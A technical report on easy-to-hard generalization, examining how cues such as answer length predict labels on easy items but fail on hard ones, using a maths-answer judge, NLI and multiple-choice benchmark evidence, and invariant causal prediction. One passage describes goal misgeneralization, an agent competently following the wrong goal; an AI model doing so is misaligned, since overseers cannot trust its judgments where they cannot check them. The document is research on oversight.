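# Spurious cues that track difficulty, and when training on easy items teaches the rule that holds on hard ones

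## Background: easy labels that two different rules can fit

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard items after training only on labelled easy ones. It matters because people can often identify the right answers to easy questions with confidence, but often cannot do so for hard questions, which tend to be the ones they want a model to answer. Developers therefore train on the easy items and hope that what the model learns carries over to the hard ones.

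A rule learned from easy items may not carry over to hard ones, because one set of labels can fit several patterns. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can score well on them by sorting landscapes, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The scenery changes between training and use in that example, whereas with easy labels the difficulty changes, and the misleading cue is some property of easy items, such as the length of an answer, that happens to go along with the right label.

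### Why the reliable labels are mostly easy ones

Hard items take a lot of work to label. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanPRM* that PRM800K, a set of human judgements on the individual steps of maths solutions, took about 800,000 labels, even though the solutions were short. Long proofs take even more work. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps of AI-written solutions to very hard maths problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives the size of the resulting benchmark as 200 proofs, so each proof took more than two and a half hours of skilled labour on average.

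A rich enough developer could pay that, but expensive labels are often wrong too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions and reference answers of several benchmarks. They found defects in 18 of 100 undergraduate items, compared with 86 of 202 graduate-level items from Humanity's Last Exam, 30 of 50 items on condensed matter theory and 21 of 56 research-level challenges. The comparison is rough, partly because the physicists checked undergraduate and Humanity's Last Exam items only when the grader had rejected a model's answers, which makes those two counts lower bounds. The undergraduate items also came from existing exercises, while experts wrote the others from scratch.

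Experts also disagree about where a hard argument goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked 18 worked physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

If such errors were random, most of them would average out in a large enough data set. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a model trained on those judgements learns the flaw. They see two possible solutions. One is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge hard work, for instance by splitting it into parts that are easier to check. The other is to train the model on easier tasks and rely on it to generalize to harder ones.

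There is a reasonable case for the second option. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ask whether developers can limit human supervision to easier tasks and still get a model that does well on harder ones. Using MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels, they train evaluators on solutions at levels 1 to 3 and use them to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. They reason partly that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, and that a model can check each step of a long solution separately. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, offer another reason. A large pretrained model may already have the knowledge that hard items require, so the easy examples would only have to draw it out.

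Both lines of reasoning need good labels on the easy items, which Sun and colleagues assume outright. They also need the model to learn the intended rule from those labels, which is harder to check. Jan Leike's post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes the hope of teaching a model the concept "truth" from questions that humans can answer, but says that using the result where nobody can evaluate it involves a "leap of faith on generalization". Bowkis and colleagues argue more formally that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task unless they can evaluate performance on it. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier work and their own that transfer is mixed where researchers do have labels for hard items to test against.

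### A judge of maths answers

Suppose a model reads a maths question and a proposed answer with its full written working, then outputs "correct" or "incorrect". The answer counts as correct when every step follows from the ones before, not merely when the final number is right. Among the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 24 reached the right final answer through reasoning that contained an error.

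The training set contains only easy questions, with answers that competent people have marked. Nearly all the correct answers are short, and most of the incorrect ones are long, because writers who get confused tend to digress. Two different rules would therefore do well on this data. One accepts an answer if its steps are valid, and the other accepts it if it is short. The rules can disagree on hard questions, where a valid answer may run for pages and a short one may skip a lemma the proof needs. The validity rule accepts the long answer and rejects the short one, while the length rule does the opposite.

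A model could realistically learn to treat shortness as a sign of correctness. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between the length of language models' responses and their accuracy, particularly on MATH. It is less clear that this correlation fades as questions get harder. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) finds that models generally fail more often on problems with longer reference solutions, which suggests that a judge that learned a fixed idea of "short" from easy questions would reject many valid answers to hard ones. But *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compares several attempts at the same question and finds that shorter attempts are more often right, with a stronger effect on harder maths questions. Relative length could therefore still help predict correctness on hard questions even if absolute length does not. The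 running example stipulates that length stops predicting correctness on hard questions, but this would need to be checked in a real data set.

Mathematics is also unusual in having mechanical checkers. The proof assistant Lean verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to help label 152,005 steps of ordinary-language proofs with no human annotation. A developer with such a tool has much less need to rely on easy labels, although *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that a formal proof establishes only the formal statement, which may itself be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, call mathematics with a sound proof checker an exceptional case and note that in many other domains an equally faithful criterion is hard even to define. So the maths judge is best taken as a stand-in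 for a judge of legal arguments or research reports, with maths supplying a clear notion of a valid step.

### Features, labels and difficulty bands

A feature is any property of an item that a model can use to make its prediction. The length of an answer is a feature, and so is the validity of its steps, although validity takes far more computation to determine. The label is the output the trainer wants for the item, here "correct" or "incorrect".

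The rule is the relation between an item's content and its correct label that holds at every difficulty. A cue is a property that predicts the labels on easy items but not, or not as well, on hard ones. Machine-learning papers usually call it a spurious feature. In the running example, the rule is that an answer is correct when its steps are valid, and the cue is shortness. Topic or writing style could be the cue in other cases.

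Ordinary training means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, a procedure that textbooks call empirical risk minimization. With $n$ training items $x_i$, their labels $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad a prediction is, it looks for

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This expression does not include hard items. If checking the steps and checking the length give the same prediction on every easy item, the two judges have exactly the same loss. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation as two settings of a model's parameters that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some functions over others) and on accidents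 such as the random starting values of the parameters.

An environment is a subset of data in which some relations between variables may differ from those in other subsets. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a set of photographs in which 80% of the cows stand on green pasture and another set, from a different country, in which 90% do. The link between cow and pasture varies between the sets, but the shape of a cow does not. Shuffling the sets together discards the information that the link varies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) instead deliberately builds training sets for text classification in which the cues have different strengths.

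A difficulty band, a group of items of similar difficulty under a stated measure, can serve as an environment. This applies the idea to a case that Arjovsky and colleagues do not mention; their examples include locations, times and experimental conditions. A problem for the trainer is that all of the labelled data come from the lower bands.

The words "under a stated measure" are needed because researchers don't agree on how to measure difficulty. Hase and colleagues use seven measures, among them school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. For a set of grade-school word problems, they count problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. Kordi and colleagues estimate difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. They use a model from educational testing, in which a test-taker of ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty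 $\beta$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$, and then sort the items into ten bands of equal size. Their scores correlate weakly at best with most of the human measures, so an item can be easy for people and hard for models, or the other way round. For someone who has only easy labels, the first measure to consider is whether people can label the item reliably.

Some measures of difficulty also make the question harder to study. One of the seven that Hase and colleagues use is answer length. If a developer sorted the proposed answers in the running example into bands by length, every answer in the lowest band would be short, correct or not, so the sorting itself would remove the cue from the training data.

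### Arrows, mechanisms and interventions

Several of the theories that bear on this problem use causal language, of which a small part is enough. A causal diagram has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. One plausible diagram for the maths judge is

$$\text{label} \leftarrow \text{validity of steps} \rightarrow \text{length} \leftarrow \text{difficulty},$$

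with one more arrow from difficulty to validity, since people and models make more mistakes on hard questions. No arrow runs from length to label, because making an answer longer does not in itself make it wrong. None runs from difficulty to label either: once the validity of the steps is settled, the difficulty of the question makes no further difference to whether the answer is correct.

A mechanism is the process that sets one variable given the variables with arrows into it. An intervention replaces a mechanism with another, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives the definition in that form. Arjovsky and colleagues have a compact example with three mechanisms, where $N(0, v)$ stands for random noise with mean zero and variance $v$:

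$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

When the task is to predict $Y$, $X_1$ behaves like a rule and $X_2$ like a cue. The best linear prediction from $X_1$ alone multiplies it by 1, whatever the value of $\sigma^2$. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone multiplies it by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is about 0.95 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and about 0.98 when it is 20. If an intervention on the third mechanism sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ stays the same, but predictions from $X_2$ become wildly wrong.

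*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others. Applied to difficulty, the principle would imply that moving from easy to hard questions changes how long valid and invalid answers tend to be, but not the mechanism that turns valid steps into a "correct" label. This is an assumption about the task, and it can be false. Interventions on a single answer are a simpler example. Padding a valid answer with harmless repetition changes its length but not its label, whereas flipping one sign in the middle makes it incorrect without making it longer or shorter.

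### Two ways to be wrong about a hard item

A judge fails on hard questions if it has learned the cue, or if it has learned the rule but cannot follow the mathematics needed to apply it. The two kinds of judge may look much the same on a list of right and wrong verdicts.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a rewarded order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully past the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, a failure that Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. The parallel with a classifier of maths answers is loose, because the classifier has no goal in any rich sense, but following the bot corresponds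 to following the cue.

The difference affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that changes that usually improve generalization may do nothing, or do harm, when a system competently pursues the wrong goal. In the milder case of the maths judge, more mathematical skill will not help while the verdict depends on length.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that following the wrong cue and lacking the ability to do the task are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as the maths judge does. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning makes it do the task well. For hard items, that tuning would normally require labels for those items, which are missing here. The pattern of errors helps somewhat, because a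 judge that follows the cue should go wrong particularly on short invalid answers and long valid ones, while inability alone gives no reason to expect that pattern. Both problems can also occur together, if a model checks the steps it can follow and relies on length for the rest.

The rest of this report is about models that fail because they learned the cue. Lack of ability comes up only where it could be mistaken for this kind of failure. The question is what makes a model learn the rule when the easy labels fit both the rule and the cue.

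## Finding cues that predict labels only on easy items

A developer with real data has to find out which properties behave like the length cue in the running example. The basic check is to sort the items into difficulty bands, list the properties that might act as cues, measure how strongly each one is associated with the label within every band, and flag any whose association changes between bands.

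### Measuring a cue band by band

For the maths judge, one measure of the length cue in band $b$ is

$$\Delta_b = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{short}, b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{long}, b).$$

If 85% of short answers and 35% of long ones are correct in the easiest band, $\Delta$ is 0.5 there. If 45% of both short and long answers to hard questions are correct, $\Delta$ is 0 for those questions, and the developer should flag length. The same measure for validity would be 1 in every band, because validity determines the label.

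Differences in percentage points can be misleading near 0% and 100%. Suppose short answers are correct 98% of the time and long ones 95% in an easy difficulty band, compared with 60% and 37% in a harder one. The gap grows from 3 points to 23, yet in both bands the odds of being correct are about 2.6 times as high for short answers. Both measures are worth computing because the gap in points is what a judge could gain by using length, while the odds ratio helps to show whether the gap was small only because nearly every answer was right.

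Difficulty bands can be unreliable too. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that the length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to difficulty, since many items that draw long reasoning can be solved by several models with little or none. A band can also mix items from different sources. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often an error in a model's written reasoning carries through to the final answer. Overall, the rate fell as the error came later. Among items with three or four steps remaining, however, the rate was highest for late errors, largely because many of those items came from one collection of harder tasks. If a developer's easy and hard bands come from different sources, a change in a cue's association with the label may likewise reflect the sources rather than difficulty.

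Developers will not think to check for some cues. To find them, a developer can train a classifier on a part of the item that should not be enough to determine the label, such as the options of a multiple-choice question without the question. If the classifier beats guessing, something in that part predicts the label, and the developer can compare the classifier's accuracy across difficulty bands.

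The bigger problem is that the check needs labels in every band, including the hard ones. Even with 100 labelled hard answers, half of them short, the margin of error on $\Delta$ is up to about 20 percentage points either way, and those labels would take more than 250 hours of skilled work at the rate of *Hard2Verify*. Splitting the easy items into finer bands and looking for a trend takes almost no effort, but whether it works depends on where the cue came from.

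### Where these cues come from

Difficulty can cause both the cue and the errors. Harder questions need longer answers and lead to more mistakes, so long answers are wrong more often even if length has nothing to do with correctness at any fixed difficulty. Suppose half of an easy training set is very easy, with 90% of answers correct and 80% of them short. The other half is a little harder, with 50% correct and 20% short. Within each half, short and long answers are equally likely to be right. In the pooled set, though,

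$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{short}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.2} = 0.82,$$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.58.$$

A judge trained on the pool can use length as a stand-in for difficulty. Such a judge would reject almost every answer to hard questions, since nearly all of those answers are long. Using finer difficulty bands exposes such a cue with only easy labels, because $\Delta$ drops towards zero once difficulty is roughly fixed.

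Finer bands may not help when the cue affects which items count as easy. People might readily approve a short valid answer and reject a long muddled one, but feel unsure about a long valid answer or a short one with a subtle gap. If the developer keeps only the items that people label confidently, most of the kept items will be ones where length and correctness happen to agree. Take a cue that agrees with the label on half of all items, which makes it useless overall. Let an item count as easy with probability 0.9 if the two agree and 0.3 if they do not. Then

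$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{easy}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75,$$

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{hard}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 0.125.$$

The cue is right on 75% of easy items and 12.5% of hard ones, so a judge that follows it does much worse than a coin toss on the hard items. This pattern comes entirely from sorting the items into easy and hard, an effect statisticians call selection bias.

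A cue that predicts labels only on easy items is difficult to spot without labels for hard items. Suppose half of all answers are correct and half are short, with no relation between the two. With the probabilities above, exactly half of the easy answers and half of the hard ones are short. Comparing the lengths of the answers that people labelled with those they skipped would therefore not reveal the cue. The developer would have to get labels for some of the skipped answers.

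Researchers sometimes do this sorting on purpose, by building a hard set from the items that a shortcut fails to solve. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) did so in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* with ARC, a collection of 7,787 school science questions. They ran two simple solvers. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence stating the question together with one of the options, and the other picked the option whose words co-occur most strongly with the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the rest became the Easy Set.

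On the test questions, the two solvers score 74% and 78% on the Easy Set but only 1% and 2% on the Challenge Set. The Challenge scores are above zero only because the solvers sometimes picked several tied options and got partial credit. The two sets have nearly the same mix of school grades, with eighth-grade questions making up 41% of each, so this is a case where human and model-based rankings of difficulty disagree.

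Part of the collapse also depends on which exact solver was used as the filter. When Clark and colleagues gave the sentence-search solver a different body of text, it scored 63% on the Easy Set and 20% on the Challenge Set, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing but no longer close to zero. A developer who reads that a cue breaks down on a published "hard" set should first check how the set was built. If its makers removed the items that the cue solves, the cue was bound to fail on the rest, and that failure is weak evidence about items that are hard for other reasons.

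### Length and correctness

Answer length is an obvious cue to check, partly because reward models (models trained to score answers) can be biased towards long answers. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models each gave ten answers to every question in MATH and in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Answers could be up to about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The correlations below are on a scale from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that longer answers were less often right.

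| Model | Questions | Correlation of length with accuracy | Mean tokens, correct | Mean tokens, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview | GSM8K | −0.53 | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview | MATH | −0.68 | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill | GSM8K | −0.16 | 667 | 842 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill | MATH | −0.72 | 2,907 | 6,521 |

On MATH, wrong answers are more than twice as long as right ones. The token limit may explain some of that gap. The average wrong answer is close to the limit, and a model that runs out of tokens before giving its final answer will usually be marked wrong.

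These figures compare answers to different questions, so difficulty could easily be driving both length and error. The study also ranked the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest, which holds difficulty fixed. The pattern is then weaker and no longer runs in one direction. DeepSeek-1.5B-Distill was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. The other model did best with its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Very short answers seem to leave out necessary reasoning, while very long ones have often gone wrong somewhere.

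*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* removes the differences between questions arithmetically. It uses 16 attempts at each question from each of ten models. If attempt $i$ at question $q$ has length $L_{qi}$ and score $c_{qi}$ (1 if correct, 0 if not), it computes

$$r = \operatorname{corr}\big(L_{qi} - \bar L_q,\; c_{qi} - \bar c_q\big),$$

where the bars mark averages over the attempts at that question. A question that is simply hard, with long answers that are all wrong, contributes nothing to $r$. The correlation is still negative for most of the models, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The stronger effect on harder maths questions appears when the study repeats the calculation within six levels of difficulty that people assigned. The correlation is most consistently significant at the top three levels and mixed lower down, where longer reasoning sometimes went with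 higher accuracy. For comparisons within a question, this is roughly the reverse of what the running example stipulates.

The pattern differs when difficulty is measured by how often the model itself solves a question. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted maths questions this way for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On questions that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct answers and lower for shorter or longer answers. On the easiest and hardest questions, length hardly mattered. The two results may be compatible, since the competition problems that people rate as hard could be the ones these models solve about half the time.

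But part of what He and colleagues found follows from how they sorted the questions. Where a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, its accuracy can't vary much with any property of its answers. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* takes this to the extreme by calling a question easy for a model if all ten answers are right and hard if all ten are wrong, so length can't predict correctness within either group. A model's own solve rate is therefore a poor way to sort questions by difficulty when checking cues in its answers. Human ratings or another model's solve rate would be safer.

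A length cutoff learned on easier questions can reject correct answers to harder ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports average answer lengths for four models on several benchmarks. On 500 problems from MATH, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct answers average 3,204 tokens and its incorrect ones 10,436. A judge that learned to separate them by length might put its cutoff halfway, at 6,820 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the model's correct answers average 6,953 tokens, so the judge would reject a correct answer of average length. The same is true for two of the other three models, and for the last one, the average correct AIME answer is only 56 tokens under the cutoff.

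Incorrect AIME answers are even longer, averaging 14,576 tokens, so length still helps predict correctness there and the judge's mistake is in the cutoff. (The AIME averages for this model come from only 64 correct and 56 incorrect answers.) This is probably a more realistic way for the maths judge to fail than length suddenly ceasing to matter. The outcome of the check can also depend on how "short" is defined. The developer might flag length when using a fixed cutoff but not when comparing answers to the same question.

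### Answer style and topic

Much of the evidence on style comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It correctly labeled 67% of the test items in SNLI, a standard data set. Always choosing the most common label gets 34%.

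One suggested explanation is that the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses took shortcuts. They often added a negation to contradict a premise, and a purpose or some other detail to write a neutral hypothesis. Length also helps predict the label. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer follow from the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then put the test items that the classifier got right into an Easy set and the others into a Hard set. The classifier's own drop from Easy to Hard again follows from how the sets were defined. The scores of three stronger models that saw both sentences are more informative. They were 92–93% on Easy items and 69–73% on Hard ones. These models probably relied on the same cues as the classifier, though the Hard items could be harder in other ways too.

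Training only on the Hard items can introduce a new spurious cue. If a developer removes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. This is the same reversal as in the selection calculation, where the cue was right on only 12.5% of hard items. *HypoNLI* (2020) built hard subsets whose labels are the opposite of those the cue predicts.

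A set that is hard with respect to one cue may be easy with respect to another. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, sampled the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI. RoBERTa, a language model trained for natural language inference, was considerably less accurate on the Hard sample. But a baseline that measures only word overlap between premise and hypothesis did better on the Hard sample than on the Easy one. So the developer has to run the check separately for each cue.

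Replacing the crowd workers with language models seems to make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three models write hypotheses using the instructions originally given to people. Classifiers that saw only these hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same type on SNLI. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a data set on Southeast Asian culture with more encouraging results. Given only the hypothesis, two models scored between 21% and 29% on both its normal and its hard items, below the 33% expected from guessing.

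However, a low score is reassuring only if the classifier had a chance to learn the cue. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, it was right 23% of the time when they prompted it and 41% after they trained it on such options. Filtering with a weak test can fail in the same way. When prompted with the options alone, models do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the HellaSwag benchmark, than on the original. But the trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% compared with 87% on the original.

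In these benchmarks, the cue does not weaken as questions get harder. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the trained classifier was right 39% of the time, 14 points better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, the classifier was right 41% of the time, 31 points better than guessing. Chandak and colleagues connect this to the use of a language model to write the extra wrong options. So the association with style can grow as questions get harder if people also change how they produce the items.

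Not all of this accuracy comes from superficial cues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. GPT-5 did best on ARC's school questions, with 56% accuracy. The researchers also read 180 of the models' explanations. One model correctly picked "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", this reasoning no longer identified the answer.

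More often, the models drew on real knowledge, for instance by guessing the missing question and answering that. On ARC, such guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% when it chose a wrong one. Accuracy on options alone therefore reflects both superficial cues and the skill the question is meant to test. *From Small to Large* (2026) finds that the strongest models can reconstruct about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their options, and that models which reconstruct more also answer more questions correctly. It notes that difficulty may partly explain this link, since questions that are easier to answer are also easier to reconstruct.

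Balepur and colleagues found that, on school and college questions, models did far better when shown the question and the answer options than when shown only the options. On graduate-level questions, three of the models did about equally well either way when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. These models may have been relying on the options when the questions were too hard for them.

Topic has had much less attention, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how its association with the label changes across difficulty bands. The nearest case is in Proebsting and Poliak's data. The word "swimming" appears about 16,000 times in the hypotheses written by GPT-4, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions, apparently because swimming is incompatible with most of the activities that the premises describe. A classifier could learn to treat the subject as a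 sign of contradiction, but the study did not break the association down by difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* mentions that a field such as algebra may need longer reasoning and also have lower accuracy, but it does not measure the effect of the field. A developer can check topic the same way as length, by comparing the share of correct answers in, say, algebra and geometry within each band.

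### Which flagged cues do harm

A cue that fails on hard items does no harm if the model never learns it. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, proposed that a cue is harmful when it is easier for the model to learn than the features that generalize, and benign when it is harder. They define a cue as harmful to a particular model if breaking the cue's link with the label would make the training labels harder for that model to predict. "Harder" here refers to the model's prediction task, not to the difficulty bands.

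They tested the idea with pairs of pictures stacked one above the other. During training, both pictures predicted the label perfectly. At test time, they blanked out the upper picture, which served as the cue. They ranked the kinds of picture by difficulty, using the average number of network layers needed before the prediction settles. This was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for items of clothing, and 6.8 for photographs of planes and cars.

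With clothing below and photographs above, the network was still right 99% of the time after the photographs were removed. With digits above instead, removing them cut its accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. The result was less clear-cut when digits were the lower picture and a plain white patch above revealed the label, with accuracy averaging 69% and varying widely between training runs.

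The paper also describes a network that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a network can recognise many patients by their treatment. Murali and colleagues found that their network ranked a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one 94% of the time when the patients had drains and 74% of the time when they did not. Patients who have not yet been treated are presumably the ones for whom a diagnosis matters most.

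By this account, the developer of the maths judge should worry most about flagged cues that the model can pick up with little computation, such as length. But the ranking of cues can change with the model. In another of the paper's examples, the position of a white patch predicts the label, which misleads an ordinary network but not one that ignores position. A developer who switches to a different kind of model would therefore have to reconsider which flagged cues are dangerous.

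## Deciding what should stay the same as difficulty changes

Developers who have flagged length as a cue know of one relation that changes with difficulty. To rely on a judge for hard answers, they also need a relation that stays the same, and a reason to expect it to hold where they have no labels. Theories of causation can provide such a reason, but only after the developers have decided how the items and labels were produced.

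### Mechanisms and the associations they produce

The principle of independent causal mechanisms, also called autonomy or modularity, is older than machine learning. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) credit the economist Trygve Haavelmo with first formalizing its main consequence, that a model that predicts a variable from its direct causes keeps working when somebody intervenes on other variables.

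For the maths judge, let $D$ be difficulty, $V$ the validity of the steps, $L$ length and $Y$ the label. The causal diagram from the background section then implies

$$P(V, L, Y \mid D) = P(V \mid D)\; P(L \mid V, D)\; P(Y \mid V).$$

The first factor is the share of answers that are valid, the second is how long valid and invalid answers tend to be, and the third is the rule. Only the first two depend on difficulty. The association between length and label follows from all three factors together, so it can change when any of them does.

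Suppose 60% of easy answers are valid, and that 71% of the valid ones and 19% of the invalid ones are short. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{short}, \text{easy}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.71}{0.6 \times 0.71 + 0.4 \times 0.19} \approx 0.85,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.35 for long answers. On hard questions, let 45% of answers be valid and 10% of each kind be short. The probability of being correct is then 0.45 at either length. These are the figures from the earlier check for cues, and they arise here without any change to the rule.

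### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning around. If the label's distribution given its direct causes is the same in every environment, then a search for sets of features with that property might reveal the causes. Their method takes data from several environments and a list of candidate features. For every subset $S$ of the features, it tests the hypothesis that the label's distribution given $S$ is the same in all the environments. It then keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes:

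$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

Suppose a developer had labels in both bands above and a list of two features, validity and length, which gives four subsets to test. The empty subset fails because the overall share of correct answers drops from 60% to 45%. Length alone fails because short answers are correct 85% of the time in one band and 45% in the other. Validity alone passes. Validity and length together also pass because length adds no information about the label once validity is in the set. Validity is the only feature in both passing subsets, so the method returns validity.

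The guarantee concerns false inclusions. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, and $S^*$ is the set of direct causes, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

A feature outside $S^*$ can remain in the intersection only if the test wrongly rejected $S^*$. However, the method isn't guaranteed to find the causes. If both bands had the same share of correct answers, the empty subset would also pass and the method would return nothing. It also returns nothing (apart from test errors) when there is only one environment. In synthetic tests in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019), the method tended to leave out true causes.

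Peters and colleagues also consider splitting a single data set into environments, as a developer does when sorting items into difficulty bands. The guarantee still holds as long as the variable used for the split is not an effect of the label. A difficulty rating that an expert gives the question before anyone answers it should qualify, but the speed of the annotators' verdict does not. Suppose annotators mark 90% of valid answers as correct. They decide quickly on 90% of the answers they reject and 50% of those they accept, and the developer calls the quickly decided items easy. Among valid answers, 83% of the easy ones and 98% of the hard ones then carry the label "correct". The relation between validity and the label appears to change with difficulty, although annotators treated every valid answer alike.

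A bigger obstacle for the maths judge is that the developer's data has no variable for validity. If the developer could compute validity, they would not need to train a judge. Arjovsky makes this objection about images, where no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label because the relevant object can appear anywhere. The model has to construct the right feature from the raw input, and Bing and colleagues prove that invariance alone cannot identify that feature. Even with interventions of any strength on every hidden cause, one can scramble the hidden variables with any invertible function and have the next stage of the model unscramble them, without changing the predictions. They note that this does not matter to someone who only wants reliable predictions. A judge could therefore work well on hard answers without containing a separate variable that corresponds neatly to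 validity.

### Four places where difficulty can act

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim study when a finding from one population carries over to another, a question they call transportability. Their notation adds a square node to a causal diagram, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out an arrow is the stronger claim, because it asserts that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations.

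Here the two populations are easy and hard items, and [D] stands for the square. It helps to separate the correct label from the one annotators record.

```
(a)   validity --> correct label --> recorded label
         |
         v
      length <-- [D]

(b)   [D] --> validity --> correct label --> recorded label
                 |
                 v
              length

(c)   validity --> correct label --> recorded label <-- [D]
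         |
         v
      length

(d)                     [D]
                         |
                         v
      validity --> correct label --> recorded label
         |
         v
      length
```

| | What difficulty changes | What stays constant | Does the rule from easy items still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | How length depends on validity | The correct label given validity | Yes |
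| (b) | The mix of valid and invalid answers, or of kinds of content | The correct label given validity, and length given validity | Yes, for kinds of content that also occur in easy items |
| (c) | How often the recorded label is wrong | The correct label given validity, but not the recorded one | Yes, but it will look less accurate |
| (d) | What counts as correct | Length given validity, but not the correct label given validity | No |

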